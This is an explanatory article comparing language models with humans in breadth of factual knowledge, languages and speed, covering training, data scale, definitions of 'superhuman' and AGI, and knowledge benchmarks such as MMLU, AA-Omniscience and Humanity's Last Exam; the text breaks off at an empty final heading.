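# Superhuman breadth of knowledge and speed in current language models

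## The three claimed advantages and where they come from

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it answers a question by generating one small piece of text after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People often argue about how these systems compare with humans in reasoning or creativity, which are hard to measure. A simpler claim, made since at least 2023, is that a current model can state facts from more fields than any one person, work in more languages, and produce text faster.

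Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the groundwork for neural networks, made the first part of the claim in May 2023, just after he resigned from Google. He told the BBC that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has" (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*). In another interview that week, he put the gap at "hundreds of times more" than any single human (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). Hinton gave no unit for that figure, and it is hard to think of one, so it is better taken as emphasis than as a measurement. He also told the BBC that GPT-4's reasoning was "not as good" as a person's.

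A month later, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* that the models of 2030 would process words about five times as fast as people, with a range from half to twenty times human speed. He also expected their owner to have enough computers to run many copies at once, which together could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Only the first estimate bears on the claim that a single copy is faster than any one person, because the 1.8 million years come mostly from the number of copies.

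Even writers who dislike ranking machines against people tend to accept that models know many languages. The essay *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* acknowledges that Google's Gemini can "speak dozens of languages", but notes that it struggled badly with a Pokémon game.

### How predicting text leaves facts behind

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a token averages about three quarters of an English word. A model's network is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in the network (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Developers set the weights using text called training data.

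Training starts from random weights and repeats one exercise. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". If the network gives "Berlin" a probability of 10%, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 90% it falls to about 0.1. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on. Over a whole text the quantity to minimise is

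−Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the bar means "given everything before it".

A model learns that Berlin is Germany's capital without anyone entering the fact. The training text mentions Germany's capital many thousands of times, and weights that favour "Berlin" in those places receive a lower penalty than weights that do not. According to *PretrainRL* (2026), this is why learning to predict text forces a model to absorb facts along with grammar. The penalty counts each token equally, whether it comes from a page of organic chemistry or Portuguese football news, so the model learns many fields and languages without anyone designing a curriculum.

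Researchers partly know where in the network facts are stored. Many suspect that the feed-forward layers, which make up much of a typical model, act as a key-value memory, in which the key is a pattern in the preceding text and the value makes certain next tokens more likely. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) cites as support "knowledge neurons", small parts of a network tied to particular facts. Knowing where a fact is stored does not explain how an ordinary question retrieves it, and *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) treats this as the missing part of the explanation.

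Because a model stores facts this way, training on "A is B" does not automatically let it answer "B is A". It recalls a fact reliably only if the training text stated that fact in varied forms, as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments. Models also struggle with rare facts because the penalty favors frequent ones. *PretrainRL* calls this imbalance a primary source of hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. A model that has seen little evidence about a minor poet's birthplace still produces a next token, and the sentence is as fluent as the one about Berlin.

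In a closed-book test, the model or person works without search, notes or tools. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and it abstains when its chances are poor. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic cited evidence that models internally track, with reasonable precision, which statements are true. He suggested that developers might reduce hallucination by making better use of that information.

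The third advantage, speed, comes more from engineering than from the training text. A model can process all the tokens of a document at once, which is why it takes "about 10 seconds to have it read and discuss a long book", as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Will LLMs lead to an artificial general intelligence?* (2025). Writing is slower, because each new token depends on the one before and needs its own pass through the network. Developers therefore try to reduce the computation each pass needs. Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any given token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection also pairs it with a much smaller network that drafts the next few tokens, so that the large one can check several at a time.

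### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge from search

Everything described so far is parametric knowledge, meaning facts that a model can state from its trained weights alone. This knowledge stops at the date when the developers stopped collecting text. Most chat products now also let the model search the web or a set of documents and add what it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Users often cannot tell whether an answer came from the weights or from retrieved text. The difference matters a lot for the claim about breadth, because a person with a search engine can also look facts up.

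Retrieval can supply facts from outside the training data, but it requires extra storage and computation, which is why *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) tries to move retrieved material into trained memory. Facts stored in a model's weights need no index, but they are harder to correct than an encyclopedia entry. *Co-LMLM* (2026) points out that changing or removing a single fact usually takes further training, which often weakens the model's other abilities. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* adds that such edits do not carry over to logically related facts.

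*In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared the two routes on questions that require chaining two facts together. A keyword search that returned its three best matches supported a correct answer 86% of the time. This fell to 68% with 200,000 distractors added to the collection, because the search had to find both sentences and often missed one. A model with the facts written into its weights, plus a single retrieved sentence, got 96%. The experiment used a small artificial set of facts, and the paper acknowledges that other ways of organising the search do better, so the exact numbers should not be generalised. The more general point is that facts in the weights can be combined without a search for each one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly argues that parametric knowledge remains essential for "fluency, speed, and integration across contexts" even when a model has search tools.

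### One training set against a lifetime of reading

Outsiders mostly have to estimate how much text the most widely used models were trained on, because their developers keep the training data secret. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes these proprietary models from open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, and from the few open-source projects that also release their data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of developers' disclosures, scores the amount of data, its languages and its subject areas as separate items.

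Reflection's report on Beam, an open-weight model, gives a full table of training data amounts. The company began with 245 billion web pages. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion, which the company filtered heavily before adding code and scientific material. The result was 13.7 trillion different tokens. The company trained Beam on some of them more than once, for a total of 23.8 trillion.

A person who reads books for an hour a day for 60 years spends 21,900 hours reading. At 240 words a minute, which is near the average for adults, that comes to about 315 million words.

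| Text | Tokens | Words, roughly | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a day for 60 years | | 315 million | 1 |
| Beam, English web pages only | 5.5 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 13,000 |
| Beam, all different text | 13.7 trillion | 10.3 trillion | 33,000 |
| Beam, counting repeats | 23.8 trillion | 17.9 trillion | 57,000 |

The English row is the most reliable, because more than a third of Beam's training data is computer code, where "three quarters of a word per token" means little. The English web pages alone would take the reader 13,000 lifetimes. Beam is not an outlier. The Allen Institute for AI trained *Olmo 3* (2025) on 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion, or about 14,000 lifetimes by the same arithmetic.

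Reflection finished this stage of training in under four weeks, on 6,144 processors. In the opening phase, each update to the weights used about 50 million tokens, which would take the reader about seven years at an hour a day. Many copies of the same network process different text in parallel, and the training program combines their contributions into one set of weights. Hinton had this kind of pooling in mind when he compared digital systems to 10,000 people who all instantly know whatever any one of them learns.

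Earlier comparisons compared models with a child. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) put GPT-3's exposure at more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times that of a ten-year-old. *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave 500 billion words, but that appears to be the token count of the whole collection, and OpenAI used only part of it. Both sources put the child's exposure at about 100 million words. Beam's distinct text is roughly 100,000 times that.

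These ratios should be discounted somewhat because much of the text on the web is repetitive, and developers now generate more repetitive text. For Arcee's Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web material, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Rephrasing adds few new facts, but it may help a model recall the old ones, since recall of a fact depends on training on it in varied forms.

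The training data is also unevenly spread across languages. Web text in languages other than English made up 5% of Beam's training tokens, which is still 1.2 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read. According to the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, around 80% of online content is in just ten languages, and only a few hundred of the world's 7,000 or more languages appear consistently online.

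Above all, the table measures exposure rather than retention. Beam has one parameter for about every 27 unique tokens in its training data. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about half a terabyte, while the text, at roughly four characters per token, would fill about 55 terabytes. The model is about a hundredth the size of the text, so it cannot hold all of it word for word, and most pages leave only a faint statistical trace. Children may also get more out of each sentence than a model can, because they hear it in a social setting, often with the things it describes in view.

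### The question in dispute

Few people who study these systems doubt that the gap in exposure is real, but they disagree about what it means. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* essay by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues that current models already have general intelligence at the human level. Much of their argument rests on breadth. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the essay, they define breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and they also require depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that "current LLMs even exceed what we demand of humans", since people credit one another with general intelligence on much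 weaker evidence.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that such intelligence has arrived only "if we squint". He traces the argument to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale on which both sides seem to place the machines. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes both within one domain.

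Patel reports the most deflationary view, that a model is "just" a compressed version of the internet, and adds that a model occasionally generates information the internet does not contain. If a model can state more facts, use more languages and write faster than any living person, is it superhumanly capable, or is it a superhuman store of text that answers in sentences?

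## What "superhuman" means and which humans are compared

People who use the word "superhuman" disagree about which humans a model has to beat. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, applies it to anything "better than most humans, or even most experts" in *Superhuman?*, an essay he published in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, when GPT-4 was still among the best models. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves the word for a system that outperforms 100% of humans. A model that outscored 95% of lawyers would be superhuman at law by Mollick's definition but not by the paper's.

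Mollick's own examples also compare models with different groups of people. In a debate study, the opponent was an average person. In a study of advice on difficult emotional situations, GPT-4 did better than 85% of people. For startup ideas, the comparison group was trained business students. Google tested a medical model against 20 primary care doctors, who texted with 149 actors playing patients, and other doctors rated the model higher on 28 of 32 characteristics. All four results count as "beating humans", but doing better than a doctor at medicine is a much bigger achievement than doing better than an average person.

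### Five baselines

Suppose a test covers n fields. Write s(p, f) for the score of person p in field f, and m(f) for the model's score there. The model could face any of these opponents:

- **The average person.** In each field, the model has to beat the mean of s(p, f) over some population, such as all adults.
- **The best single generalist.** This is one person, the same in every field, with the highest average anyone reaches. The model's average has to exceed the largest value of (1/n) Σ s(p, f), where the sum runs over the fields.
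- **The best specialist in each field.** Here the opponent changes with the subject. The model needs m(f) > s(p, f) for every person p and every field f.
- **A team of specialists.** If the members pass each question to the right colleague, they score as well as the best specialists do separately. They may do better on questions that need two fields at once, though they lose time talking to each other.
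- **A person with tools.** This can be anyone above, plus a search engine, books or a calculator, within a stated time limit.

The average person sets a low standard for comparison on specialised material. Mollick reports that non-specialists score 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, where guessing among the four options would earn 25%. Experts score about 90% in their own fields. Charts of AI progress often treat the expert figure as a single human level, but it combines lawyers' marks in law with doctors' marks in medicine, so it can be correct even if nobody could score 90% on the whole exam.

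Tools make it harder to choose which humans to compare. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the human baseline is a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. He also describes a much higher "civilization baseline", the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people who set the human score should have tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would not be very informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. By the same logic, the realistic alternative to a language model for many factual questions is a person with a search engine.

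### Two readings of "better than any human"

The difference between a generalist and a set of specialists is easiest to see with invented scores.

| | Law | Chemistry | Music | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law specialist | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43.3 |
| Chemistry specialist | 20 | 90 | 20 | 43.3 |
| Music specialist | 20 | 20 | 90 | 43.3 |
| Generalist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
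| Team of the three specialists | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The model in the table is better than any human in the sense that no person has a higher average. Its average is 25 points above the generalist's. It does not meet the stricter definition, that no person beats it in any field, because each specialist outscores it by 15 points in their own field. Any model that met the stricter definition would also have the highest average, but a model can have the highest average without meeting it, as this one does.

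A test designer can also widen the model's lead over specialists just by adding subjects. A specialist who scores 90 in one field and 20 in the rest averages 20 + 70/n on a test of n fields that includes their own. On a test of their field alone, the specialist scores 90 and beats the model. With two fields the average drops to 55, already well behind the model, and with fifty it drops to 21.4.

The comparison also depends on weighting every field equally. If the home field counts for a share w of the total, the specialist wins when 90w + 20(1 − w) > 75, or when w is above about 79%. A weight that high is normal for a job, though it may seem extreme for an exam. A law firm, for example, has little use for its lawyers' knowledge of chemistry.

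Counting the fields a model or person passes in fits the ordinary meaning of breadth better than averaging scores across fields, but the count depends on the pass mark. At 70, the model passes in three fields, each specialist in one and the generalist in none. At 80, each specialist still passes in one field and the model in none, so every specialist has more breadth than the model. At 50, the generalist ties with the model. A claim that a model "knows more fields than anyone" is therefore incomplete without a pass mark.

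### Who belongs in the comparison group

Percentiles also depend on which people are compared. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify. Mollick describes a later paper that put GPT-4 in the 69th percentile of all test takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The second figure is lower because it leaves out the people who failed, who would not be allowed to practise anyway. Newer models do far better on exams of this kind, but the choice of group would affect their percentiles in the same way. Mollick also points out that the questions may have been in the training data, and that passing the bar does not make anyone a good lawyer.

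The invented model shows the same effect. Its score of 75 in chemistry is higher than those of three of the four people in the table. If the comparison includes only the two who know some chemistry, the model outscores the generalist but does not outscore the chemist.

Morris and colleagues try to define stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They complain that definitions like this one don't specify which tasks or which people. Above the lowest stage, they set a demanding standard by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English.

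The scheme has two axes. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Its levels are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. A general system is rated by the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few outstanding results do not raise its rating. The model in the table is Competent if the generalist counts as a skilled chemist, lawyer and musician, but Emerging if only the specialists count as skilled.

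Breadth alone therefore counts for little on this scheme. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI, because they could discuss many topics, perform many tasks and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial, but replied that a model must also perform well, and that one that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging overall, though Competent at short essays and simple coding. They rated AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman at that task.

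The scheme is less useful for measuring breadth than depth because it has five levels of AI performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". A model that is competent in 40 fields could get the same label as one that is competent in 400. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-level split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues also decline to say what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people are inconsistent too.

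Placing a model at the 90th percentile of skilled adults also requires testing skilled adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind framework, concludes that existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Other definitions of AGI set very different human baselines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and divides intelligence into ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models were proficient on tests that drew on knowledge but had serious deficits elsewhere, especially in storing new long-term memories, so their wide knowledge was not enough to match even one educated adult. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition, which extends the best-specialist baseline to every human cognitive skill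 by requiring an AI to perform each one "better than the smartest humans".

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his book, Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it can "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The phrase is ambiguous in the same way as the three-field table, because the "best" minds could mean the best all-rounders or the best person in each domain. Bostrom then distinguishes three ways to be superintelligent, and breadth plays a different role in each.

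A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Broad knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient under this definition, so a mind with an ordinary person's knowledge would qualify if it ran fast enough.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system (EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*). This form of superintelligence is the closest to breadth, since groups are often strong because their members know different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that one fast system with varied approaches could have the same advantage. Companies and academic fields are plausible examples of collective intelligence, so the comparison now includes organisations as well as individuals. The invented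 model, which scores 75 in everything, loses to the team that scores 90 in everything.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*). It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and the reading-group guide compares its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. A model that can state facts from a hundred fields does not qualify on that basis alone, because some person could usually have stated each fact.

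Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others. In one passage, he also gave more weight to breadth, imagining that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was extended to cover something like the Library of Congress. He wrote that such a system "knows much more than any human being and thinks vastly faster" and so is "(at least) weakly superintelligent". People now make nearly the same claim about language models.

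Wilks did not accept it. He granted that the quantity of text a system holds is relevant, but argued that Watson won largely because it pressed the buzzer without a human delay, and that it did not understand the texts it searched. He also observed that very fast calculators had existed for decades without anyone thinking them intelligent. Some of this applies only to Watson, which ran question-answering techniques from the 1990s over a fixed set of documents. A language model builds its answers differently and can do much more with them. But Wilks still seems right that the amount of text in a system does not determine how well the system can use it.

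### A standard that no individual meets

The *Nature* essay by Chen and colleagues starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". If "a human" means a top expert in each task, no individual qualifies, because the best number theorists are not also the best physicists. Yet individual people are the standard examples of general intelligence, so a standard that requires expertise in everything must describe something else. In the table, none of the four people would meet a requirement of 90 in every field, and only the team would.

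The argument is valid, and I see no plausible way to reject its premises without denying that ordinary people are intelligent. But it only removes a requirement. It does not show that a model meets the right one or is superhuman. The essay has a separate, higher standard for "superhuman". As Johnson explains, it sorts the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several domains; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. It calls the top tier "superhuman" even though a few humans have reached it. In February 2026, the essay placed the leading models in the expert tier.

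Many of the replies addressed issues other than the baseline. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on many separate tasks does not establish. Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind* to treating people and models as comparable black boxes, since engineers know the mechanism that produces a model's answers. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the bigger problem is the essay's question. A commenter at Daily Nous did question the baseline, noting that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that need a body.

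The objection most relevant to breadth came from a commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). The commenter argued that if it is unfair to expect a model to match physicists at physics, because no human has mastered every discipline, then it is also unfair to ignore the model's huge memory, vast data, and great computing power and energy, which no human has. In the commenter's view, a person with those resources should do at least as well. The commenter suggested comparing the machine with a human who has the same demands on energy and space, and likened the current practice to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that "we achieved flight".

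Chen and colleagues had already answered a similar complaint, that models need far more data than children do. They wrote that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took one year. By the same reasoning, a model's ability can be judged without considering how much energy and text were used to train it.

This answers only part of the objection. The two chess masters have the same kind of memory, whereas a model takes the exam with a larger memory than a person has. Its lead in breadth is still real, but that breadth is weaker evidence of intelligence than it would be in a person. When a person knows law, chemistry and music well, we take it as a sign of intelligence partly because learning all three is so hard with a human memory, and the model did not face that difficulty.

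## Tests of factual knowledge across many fields

The simplest way to compare a model's breadth of knowledge with a person's would be to ask both the same questions from dozens of fields. Researchers have asked models such questions since 2020 but have seldom asked people, so several commonly used human scores are estimates.

### MMLU and its human estimates

For several years the standard test of breadth was MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

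The two human scores that Mollick quotes, 35% for non-specialists and 90% for experts, both come from Hendrycks's team, but the first is much better supported. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, answered questions and got 34.5% right. The team estimated the expert score without testing experts. It used the 95th-percentile score for subjects that drew on a real exam, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where no such score was available.

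Models now exceed 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors. A harder version, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options per question, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 10%. The top score on MMLU-Pro had reached 90.1% by January 2026, when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped it from its main index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Some of the remaining errors on MMLU are due to flaws in the test. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contain mistakes.

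One person is unlikely to score 90% across the 57 subjects in MMLU, so a model that does so supports a claim of breadth. But each question is multiple choice with four options, and the questions have been on the public web for six years. A high score may therefore partly reflect recognizing the right answer among the options, or having trained on the questions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis built to avoid both problems. Every question requires a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, with no options to choose from. The company released only a tenth of the original questions. The test is also closed-book.

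The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The team avoided trivia and chose economically important domains in which people increasingly use language models. Together, these domains account for 44% of US wages.

An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from single facts in authoritative material, such as official software documentation. It revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also discarded questions about the source rather than the subject, such as when a page of the Python documentation was last modified. To keep the set difficult, the team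 tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to help choose which to keep. The questions were meant to have answers that only an expert in the field would know.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" counts as incorrect. Saying that it would need to check a table counts as the model not attempting the question. The instructions tell the model that it is better to say it does not know than to get the answer wrong. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

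Let c, p and i be the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, a the number of abstentions, and N the total. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% in November 2025. Out of every 100 questions, it got 39 right and about 49 of the other 61 wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got fewer right (36) but also fewer wrong (about 31), and its net score of 4.8 was the best of any model.

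The three measures are connected. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then

net score = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

A model can raise its net score by knowing more or by guessing less. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models they tested. Accuracy is therefore the more direct measure of breadth, though it may miss some knowledge because a cautious model sometimes withholds a correct answer.

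### From 39% to 79% in about a year

At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to the announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The leading scores have since risen a great deal. The middle row below comes from the version of the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis showed in September 2026, and the last row from the current one, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

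| | Questions | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original 6,000 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| September 2026 | Original 6,000 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | Version 1.1 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The first and last rows use different questions, so the 40-point rise in accuracy is not a strict measurement. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). It removed questions that it had already published or that had become too easy to separate the models, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or mistaken (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Net scores fell by two points on average, so the new set is slightly harder for most models, and the comparison probably understates the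 improvement. However, the revisions may have helped the strongest models, which are the most likely to have given right answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Most of the rise came before the questions changed.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 in every 100 questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model got about 12 in every 100 wrong and either partially answered or declined about nine. About one in eight of its definite answers was therefore false. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, guessed more freely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 93.4% of the original questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which works out to about 24 wrong answers in every 100.

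The 79% score may include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safety filters flag some requests to its Fable models, and the tested configuration can pass these to another Anthropic model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the first Fable 5 sent about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly scientific questions, to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between testing Fable alone and testing it with this fallback. The choice matters less for comparing models with people than for ranking models, because the substitute is also a language model working without tools.

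Models are stronger in some subjects than in others. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### The missing human score

Neither the paper nor the leaderboard reports a human score, so the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 beats everyone on AA-Omniscience is an inference. A hypothetical example shows how many assumptions it depends on.

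Suppose that a person can answer 90% of the questions in two topics, perhaps because they trained in one field and work in another, and 10% in the other forty. If every topic counts equally, their accuracy is

(2 × 90 + 40 × 10) / 42 ≈ 14%.

The 10% is a guess, and it may be too high for expert questions that aren't multiple choice. But even a much higher guess leads to the same conclusion. If the person scored 30% in the forty unfamiliar topics, their average would rise only to 33%. To average 79%, they would need about 78% in each of those forty topics and 90% in their own two. Alternatively, if they still scored 10% outside their expertise, they would need to be an expert in 37 of the 42 topics. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but a person who could do it would be very unlike any known scholar.

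A specialist who admits ignorance does surprisingly well on the net score, because saying "I don't know" doesn't lower it. If the same specialist answers only questions on their own two topics, gets 90% right and 10% wrong, and says "I don't know" on the other forty topics, their accuracy is just 4.3%. Their net score is 3.8, close behind the best model of November 2025. A year later, the same strategy would leave them more than 60 points behind the best model.

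A specialist may still beat the model in their own field, like the hypothetical lawyer and chemist described earlier. There are no published specialist scores to test this either, and the 90% figure is an assumption.

The way the team selected questions also handicaps the models. The team used models' results to keep the set difficult, and version 1.1 dropped questions that models had largely mastered, but nobody removed questions because people found them easy. People would therefore do better relative to models on the remaining questions than on a random sample of facts from the same fields.

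### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers tested each submission on leading models of the day and rejected it if the models could answer it. Some questions need specialised knowledge and others need long reasoning, and Scale Labs describes the exam as a test of both.

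GPT-4o, one of the best-known models when the exam appeared in January 2025, scored about 3%. By August 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded was Claude Fable 5's 55.5%, and Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% the next month.

By then researchers had questioned the exam's own answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, took up concerns about faulty questions and produced a revised set. The exam's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools, and in October 2026 it published separate results for the two halves:

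| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The two models tie on the reasoning questions, so Opus 5.5's entire lead comes from the knowledge questions. The models score higher on reasoning than on knowledge, which is the opposite of what people would expect if they think language models are good at facts and weak at reasoning. One plausible explanation is that a model can work through a difficult derivation by generating more tokens, but it can't produce an arbitrary fact it never learned, however long it thinks. The gap doesn't show that models generally reason better than they remember, because experts wrote both sets of questions to be hard, and the two sets may not be equally hard.

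The exam comes without a score for any individual person, but its design implies one for a very large team. Each question's writer presumably knew the answer, so if every question went to its writer, the contributors would together score close to 100%, apart from the faulty questions. Each would answer two or three questions on average. Most would do very badly alone. An average subject has at most 25 of the 2,500 questions, so an expert who answered everything in one such subject and nothing else would score at most 1%. Mathematicians have a better chance because mathematics makes up about two fifths of the original exam, though few could answer questions from every branch of it.

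Unlike most well-known expert tests, GPQA has measured scores for people, including non-experts with web access, but it covers only biology, physics and chemistry.

### FACTS Parametric and the choice of questions

Google DeepMind released FACTS Parametric in December 2025 as part of a larger set of factuality tests. It has about 2,100 questions, half of them private, and a model must answer them from its weights alone. The answers are all in Wikipedia, and the questions are more like those in a pub quiz than those in a professional exam. One asks who played the harmonica on the theme tune of *The Rockford Files*, an American detective series of the 1970s.

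Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 76.4%. A few weeks earlier, the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience had been 39%. The scores come from different models, but much of the gap must be due to the questions. Models are routinely trained on Wikipedia, and other websites repeat many of its facts, whereas a detail from a technical manual may appear in only one or two places. A score on either test therefore depends heavily on which facts its designers chose to ask about, and does not measure the share of human knowledge that a model has stored.

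### Contests against quiz players

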